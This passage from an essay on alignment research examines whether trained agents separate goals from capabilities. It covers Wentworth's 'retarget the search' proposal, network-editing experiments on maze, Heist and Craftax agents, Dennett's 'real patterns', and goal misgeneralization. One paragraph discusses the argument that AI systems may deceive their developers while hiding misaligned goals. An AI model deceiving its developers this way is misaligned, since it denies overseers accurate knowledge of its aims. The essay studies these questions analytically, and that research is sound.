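In one of them, the whole system is an A* search with a single built-in objective. Shah saw no reason why training would give such a system general heuristics, since with only one objective it should learn shortcuts specific to that objective.

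In the other design, search is a tool used by another part of the system, which chooses subgoals, turns them into search problems, and carries out the resulting plans. The search can then accept many goals, but the other part makes the important choices. Shah asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed concept such as "human values". He wondered why, if the system could still work after that, training hadn't already done the same with a fixed concept of reward.

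Wentworth imagined something like the search tool, except that the search would choose many of its own subgoals as it called itself on smaller problems. Developers would replace only the goal of the "outermost call", which starts all the others. On a drive to Seattle, "reach Seattle" is the outermost goal and "reach Sacramento" is an inner one. Changing the outermost goal to "reach Denver" should make the search choose new intermediate stops without further editing.

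Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He expected further problems in the details, such as where the system keeps its concepts. But he still expected real systems to be more closely adapted to their training, with search playing a minor role.

They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He argued that people can take on almost any task, citing examples from an acquaintance's job such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He admitted that most people spend little time searching in this way and mostly rely on habit.

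These examples show that people can accept many inner goals, but not that a person has one outermost goal that someone could swap for another. The same person might take on each task for a mixture of money, friendship and pride. The Heist network raises a similar difficulty, because collecting a key may only be an inner step towards the gem.

### A chess engine that hoards pawns

Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought the best algorithms for any objective would be hard to retarget because of how they become efficient. The example was Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics highly specialized for winning. Suppose someone wants it to hoard pawns. (The commenter's version of the goal was to maximize the largest number of pawns one ever has. A player already has the maximum of eight at the start of the game, so a better version would be to keep as many pawns as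 possible for as long as possible.)

The search would still work, because the rules of the game are the same. But the heuristics Stockfish uses to judge which positions are promising would mislead it. They might favour sacrificing three pawns for an attack on the king, for instance. Its endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, would also be useless. A player who wants to win usually promotes a pawn to a queen when it reaches the far side of the board, whereas a player hoarding pawns would avoid this because it loses a pawn. Someone would have to recompute the tables.

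The agent in the corridor had the same problem when its reward weights changed, because its predictions still described an agent that always goes right. By the same reasoning, an AI system with a concept of human values may still be unable to estimate well how its actions will affect those values in the long run.

The commenter expected such heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a system without them would be hopelessly slow, not just a little worse. Wentworth mostly agreed that training favours specialized heuristics, but replied that highly specialized systems won't be the generally intelligent ones that pose most of the risk. The commenter answered that general intelligence can be very uneven, as in humans, who seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go.

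A third participant suggested that a retargeted system might not need to be as good at its new goal as it was at its old one. Developers with tools this powerful could probably retarget all the relevant systems, which would then pursue human values "inefficiently but well enough to save the day". The commenter replied that even moderate competition would matter, because the gap in efficiency could be far larger than a factor of ten.

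This part of the debate makes the interventional split a matter of degree. One could measure how much skill survives an edit by

R = (E − U) / (T − U),

where each letter stands for an agent's average score on the new goal: E for the edited agent, U for the agent before the edit, and T for an agent trained for that goal. If U is 2, T is 10 and E is 6, then R is 0.5, so the edit achieves half of what training would. The Stockfish argument predicts that R will be close to 0 for any goal unlike the old one. Whether 0.5 would be enough depends on how much competition the edited system faces.

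### Naming the target

The proposal also requires a concept for the search to aim at, and a system's concept may not be precise enough, because training makes a network's concepts only as precise as its task requires. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. If someone had pointed a search at its concept of the line, the search might well have led to the gem.

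A retargeted system might also behave well at first, then learn finer distinctions that split the concept its goal refers to in two. The original edit doesn't determine which of the new concepts the goal now refers to. This is sometimes called a pointer problem, because the goal only points to a concept, and the concept can change. Developers can't solve it by writing a better definition, because the edit can only use concepts that the system already has.

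One possible remedy is to reward the system for the intended target throughout training, so that its concept of the target becomes more precise as it learns. But developers would then need to define the target well themselves, and training on a poor substitute would risk the kind of failure that retargeting was meant to prevent.

Wentworth has kept the proposal and now works mainly on this part of it. In *The Plan* (2023), his preferred route to alignment is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, choose a good target among them, and then retarget the search. In *The Plan* (2025), the outline is the same and natural abstraction is still the main obstacle.

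His standard example of a natural abstraction is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so often that any uncertainty about their motion soon grows until their individual paths can't be predicted. The only facts still useful for predicting the gas are then its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for any observer, human or not, so any system that has to predict gases has a reason to learn these concepts.

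A reader of the 2025 update objected that human values aren't like this. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. What people would want after long reflection also depends on how human minds work, and an AI system probably wouldn't form a concept of it without being taught. Even if the system were taught the concept, the reader found it hard to see how anyone could point a search at it. The gas example doesn't answer this objection, because its important quantities come from the physics of the gas and not from the observer.

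Finding the search process could be just as difficult. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond familiar algorithms. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an undated overview of the field, describes retargeting as finding components that resemble a utility function and replacing calls to them with calls to "user values". This assumes that a network has such components and calls them in a recognizable way, which is close to assuming that its structure splits into a goal and a capability.

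### Evidence from small networks

The small networks provide some evidence about the search assumption, but each result lacks something that retargeting would need.

| Network | What an edit changed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The agent's response to one hazard | Any change of target |
| Maze | Where the cheese seemed to be | A new kind of target, and evidence of a search |
| Heist | Which object the agent collected | A test in complicated mazes |
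| Sokoban | The plan | A new goal for the search |
| Successor features | The weights on the reward | Skill in places the old goal never led to |

Mini and colleagues described their edit to the maze network as "locally retargeting the search", but nobody has shown that this network searches. The evidence of search is strongest for the Sokoban network, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* says the environment makes retargeting infeasible there. This is presumably because the game has few possible goals besides putting boxes on targets.

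Two projects set out to test Wentworth's idea directly. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) describes an agent in a 4 by 4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. The agent earned nearly 1 point for picking up the valuable key and 0.1 for any other, and the valuable key alternated between purple and blue about every 246,000 steps. This schedule resembles the alternating goals that produced modules in Kashtan and Alon's circuits more closely than Brown and Young's two-stage training does.

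At first the agent needed more than one phase to learn either task. Later, its average score was low after each switch but usually recovered to between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end of the phase. Results were similar across ten random seeds, although some agents temporarily got worse again. The researcher took the quick recovery as a sign that the network keeps structure useful for both tasks, and guessed that the network represents its goal separately.

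The recovery is good evidence of shared skill. Avoiding the obstacle and walking up to a key are the same in both phases, so the agent doesn't have to learn them again. But it would also recover quickly if its colour preference were spread over many weights that each needed only a small change. The researcher planned to edit the network to make it collect a key of a colour it had never been trained to pursue. That would be a much better test, but the post reports no such edit.

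The other project studied the Craftax agent, whose goal the researcher could not change by editing activations. Craftax seemed a promising place to find a retargetable search because its many tasks draw on the same skills, such as fighting and navigation. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and penalizing changes to the weights. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, out of 5 million, into the original agent made it as good at the new task as the retrained copy (R is about 1 on the scale above).

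This intervention is impressive, but it isn't retargeting in Wentworth's sense, because the researcher had to retrain the agent for each goal to find which weights to copy. The copied weights also seem to contain some skill. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot, which the researcher attributes to the tasks requiring similar abilities. If the weights held only a goal, there would be less reason for the overlap to depend on shared skills.

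When the agent received both sets of weights, it mostly pursued both goals at once. This suggests that it has separate tendencies that can be strengthened individually, rather than a single destination field in which a second entry would replace the first. The researcher concluded that the agent has partly retargetable "reflexes" for particular goals, but no long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. All but two of the rewards were for things the agent had already been rewarded for doing once, and those two were for actions that help it explore. A goal that had never been useful in training, such as standing next to a cow without harming it, would be a harder test of whether the agent can use its skills for something new.

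## Whether the split is in the network or in the description

The researcher saw "reflexes" in the Craftax agent, but someone else could say it had several goals, or no goals and only a set of habits. People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about this. Some think the split between goal and capability is a fact about the network's mechanism, others that it is a summary that predicts behaviour well, and others that it comes from the habit of talking about goals.

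### Goals as parts of the mechanism

On the first view, an agent has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and guides its actions. Hubinger and colleagues took this position on mesa-optimizers, and Wentworth's proposal depends on it being true of future AI systems. The best argument for it is that two agents can act alike in every test but respond differently to an edit, as the car with a navigation system and the mouse with a table of moves would. A description of their routes does not include this difference.

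The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a similar view of people. He thought beliefs were real only if the pattern we see in someone's behaviour also exists as structures in the brain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls this "industrial-strength Realism".

Anyone who holds this view has to say which part of the network counts. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that agents can intend outcomes even if they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. For agents that estimate future reward, it suggests using disappointment to test what they were aiming for. By this test, the CoinRun agent was aiming for the end wall it ran through, because the critic's estimate of future reward fell once the agent had passed the wall.

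The view also matters to arguments about AI risk. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the argument that AI systems are likely to deceive their developers because a deceptive system could have many different goals, while an honest system's goals must be harmless. Part of the essay argues against "goal realism", roughly the view that an AI has a goal as a separate thing inside it. Belrose, who co-wrote the essay, later explained that this was a fallback argument for people who still want to treat the possibilities as equally likely. Counting possible goals makes most sense if the network has a place that could hold any of many different goals.

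### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it should believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. This works for a chess program even if one knows nothing about its code.

In "Real Patterns", Dennett argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

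By this standard, the CoinRun agent really pursues the right-hand end of the level, because that description predicts its behaviour in thousands of levels and is far shorter than a list of its moves. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. It adds that narrow reinforcement-learning agents may do this only in limited environments. Zhao also defended the distinction between goal and capability failures only as a description of behaviour.

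Dennett shows that a neat pattern doesn't require a neat mechanism. He compares two programs that produce black bars. One prints perfect bars and then adds random errors. The other scatters black dots around five centres to make blurred bars, then sharpens the edges by repeatedly picking a narrow strip three dots high and giving all its dots the majority colour.

The maze network may be more like the second program. If many channels each push the mouse towards some move, the combined pushes could make the mouse look as if it is pursuing a target that no part of the network represents. Dennett would still call the goal real, and would say it has causal power because changing it changes what happens. In his example, the meaning of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does.

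Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, in which a system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. For a network, a program that reads the target from one channel could be short. If the program had to do most of the route-finding, the pattern would be partly in the program. This brings the second view closer to the first. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also combines the two views, since it measures goal-directedness using a policy's internals but defines it using the intentional stance.

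### Goals as products of vocabulary

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They mainly criticize a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes for that goal.

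If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is as good as the best strategy. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, whether the mouse counts as a collector of black holes depends on how the researcher sets up the model. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this result may deal with some of these cases.

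Their problem of granularity is harder to avoid. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. The same problem arose with the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Further tests can rule out some candidates, but a finer, untested distinction always remains.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence about a maze policy. Many different weights can produce the same behaviour, so the classifiers could succeed only if separately trained networks encoded the task in a similar way, whereas editing channel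 55 requires only an encoding that works in one network. Both tasks also consisted of sorting data points, so these networks had no target to navigate to.

The argument about description is stronger, but it doesn't make all descriptions equally good, because some predict behavior better than others. Dennett compares the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns but doesn't yield reliable predictions. Describing the CoinRun agent as pursuing the coin would lead us to predict, wrongly, that it would turn back for a coin it had passed.

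### A constant called the goal

If "goal" only has to name something in a description, it is easy to find one in any policy. Take a policy π and define a procedure F, which receives a picture s and a constant c:

F(s, c) = π(s) if c is "right-hand end", and "stand still" otherwise.

When c is set to "right-hand end", F behaves exactly like π. Every policy, even a random one, therefore consists of a procedure and a constant that one can call its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann make much the same point with a planner that ignores its reward. The constant is well defined but not necessarily useful, like Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

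Saying that a policy splits into a goal and a capability is meaningful only if other values of c make the agent competently pursue other goals. F does not meet this requirement because every other value of c makes the agent stand still. The test for an interventional split applies the same requirement to a network's internals.

The requirement is still too easy to meet. Someone could train 100 separate networks, one for each target, and use c to choose between them. The combined system would pursue all 100 targets competently, but its parts would share no skill, and c would just be the name of a network. Dennett makes a related point about names. Someone can transmit a picture by sending the letter F if both sides have agreed to call it F. But naming every possible picture of 900 dots takes 2⁹⁰⁰ names, so a name can need up to 900 bits, as many as the picture itself.

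A useful split should therefore also save length. If L is the length of the shortest description, then

L(F) + Σ L(c) should be much less than Σ L(π_c),

where the sums run over the goals and π_c is a separate policy for goal c. F should also work for goals that nobody used in building it. A car's navigation system passes, because one route-finder serves every address, including new ones. The 100 networks fail on both counts.

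The constant can also vary between agents instead of within one. Brown and Young, for example, predicted many agents' choices from a few shared numbers and each agent's training history. A description with a replaceable goal thus summarizes the whole group, even if no edit could change any single agent's target. That is enough if the split only has to be a useful summary, but not if it has to be in the mechanism.

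### Scoring skill without choosing a target

The capability half also has a problem. Langosco and colleagues count a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin as capable only if it reaches the end of the level, which is success at the proxy goal. Saying that the agent kept its capability then describes the same observation as saying that it pursued the end of the level. An agent that skilfully stayed alive near the start for all 1,000 steps would count as incapable.

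Abdel Sadek and colleagues face the same difficulty on levels where the two goals differ, because their evidence of skill there is the agent's score on the proxy. In keys and chests, they found it hard to define a proxy goal, so they reported the average number of keys the agent carried. The agent can reach at most three chests in these levels, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it gives too much priority to collecting them. Whether the agents seem capable depends partly on which proxy the researchers chose. Their check on levels where the goals coincide doesn't depend on that choice, but it measures skill in different levels.

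One reply is that jumping over pits and dodging enemies serve many goals, so researchers could score these skills for each obstacle:

skill = obstacles survived / (obstacles survived + deaths).

An agent that got past 9,900 obstacles and died at another 100 would score 0.99, whichever direction it was going. If the score stayed the same after the coin moved, we could conclude that the agent had kept its skill at jumping and dodging, without having to assume what its target was. Hilton and colleagues' counts of failures by hazard come close to this measure, but they are per level, so an agent that met more saws would look less skilful even if it dodged them just as well.

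The score isn't completely neutral. An agent that never moves may meet no obstacles and have no score, and an agent whose goal was to hit saws would score badly however precisely it aimed. But the score is neutral between goals that require survival, including the two that matter in CoinRun, so the objection counts more against how researchers have measured capability than against the distinction itself.

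Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar method by Everitt and colleagues for language models. It estimates a model's capabilities in controlled tests, then works out the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and so measures how willing the model is to use them for a given task. Rajcic and Søgaard think this could in theory handle some of their problem cases.

### A decision tree that follows the wall

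A decision tree is a policy made of yes-or-no questions, where each answer leads to another question or to an action. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained one with PPO to play DistShift, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Each question in the tree is whether a certain object is at a certain position in the agent's 3 by 3 view.

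The agent solved the training level consistently. Marton could see from the tree that it had learned only to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to go around lava. When Marton put the goal and the lava in random places, the agent got stuck. Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization and reports that policies without a readable tree behave the same way. After retraining with random positions, the agent solved the altered levels.

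The label of goal misgeneralization doesn't seem to fit an agent that can't get round lava. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that an agent that misgeneralizes its goal stays competent, and in Friedl and colleagues' proof such an agent even has a correct model of how its environment works. The agent that can't get round lava falls far short of this. It also trained on a single layout, which did little to encourage a skill that would work elsewhere.

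However, "stuck" could mean two things. An agent that stops in front of lava has a capability failure. One that follows the wall to the old corner and stays there has reached a proxy goal, like the mouse that goes to the corner of the maze. Marton's altered levels change the goal and the lava together, and the thesis doesn't report how often the agent stopped in each place. Moving only the goal would be a better test, especially in rooms of different shapes. If the agent still found its way to the top-right corner, "goal misgeneralization" would be a reasonable label.

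The tree is a useful case because we can inspect all of it. On Marton's reading, it contains rules about the neighbouring squares but no destination, so someone looking for goals in the mechanism would find none. Someone taking the intentional stance would compare "it wants the corner" with "it follows the wall". Both fit the training level, but only the second explains why the agent should get stuck elsewhere. The word "goal" may have seemed natural because the game has a goal square and the agent missed it. This gives the third view some support, since the diagnosis seems to have come from the vocabulary. But we can test the diagnosis by moving the goal square, so the difference between a goal failure and a capability failure is more than a choice of words.

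### Two goals or many contextual rules

Mini and colleagues expected their maze network to have a cheese goal and a top-right goal. At first they treated mazes that didn't fit as "exceptions", which they later called a mistake. Dennett describes a dispute of this kind between two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both win money, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which pattern is right.

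The researchers draw their alternative from shard theory, in which an agent has several goals, each active in particular contexts and made of smaller parts that researchers can influence separately. In this view, motivations exist in the mechanism but do not form one fixed objective. The contexts in which a goal is active should depend on what led to reward in training. Only cheese near the top right led to reward, so cheese there should attract the mouse more strongly, and it does.

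Dennett's test can be applied to this network. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, recording whether the mouse reached the cheese takes one bit per maze. The table gives rough estimates of how many bits it takes to predict the outcomes with a rule and record only its errors, assuming the published accuracies hold for all the mazes.

| Description | Correct predictions | Bits needed |
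|---|---|---|
| List of every outcome | n/a | 5,239 |
| "It reaches the cheese" | 71.4% | 4,520 |
| Depends on how far the cheese is from the fork | 75.9% | 4,170 |
| Depends also on how far the cheese is from the corner | 82.4% | 3,520 |

Writing down the last rule takes four numbers, or about 130 bits at ordinary computer precision, which is far fewer bits than the rule saves. The third row is roughly what one would expect from a mouse that has two goals of fixed strength and gives up on the cheese when it is too far away, but the contextual description does better.

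But someone who thinks the mouse has two goals could say that it wants cheese more when the cheese is near the corner. That description would make the same predictions with the same four numbers, so it would differ from the contextual rules only in wording. The two-goal description is a real alternative only if the strength of each goal is fixed, or at least varies less than the contextual rules allow.

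Contextual rules can also fit noise. The original post had a fourth feature, the distance from the fork to the corner, whose effect had the opposite of the expected sign. The sign often flipped when the researchers fitted random subsets of their features, so they concluded that the effect was a statistical artefact. Predictions made in advance are a better guide. Before the study, Turner used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese would matter even after controlling for the number of steps. The first results agreed, but that distance turned out to be the least reliable of the three remaining features.

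Other tests, such as blocking the mouse's usual route, could distinguish between the descriptions more clearly. A mouse with a goal should find another way, whereas a mouse with local rules might keep pushing towards the blocked passage. The existing mazes have no loops, so this test would need new mazes that do.

Editing the network can also provide evidence that Dennett's two bettors, who could only watch, did not have. Weakening a single cheese goal should reduce the pull of cheese throughout the maze, whereas weakening one of several contextual rules should matter only in some places. Channel 42, unlike channel 55, has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. This difference favours contextual rules, but the researchers judged it mostly by eye. A stronger test would switch off each of the 11 cheese-tracking channels in turn and use results from other mazes to predict where the mouse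 will stop going for cheese.
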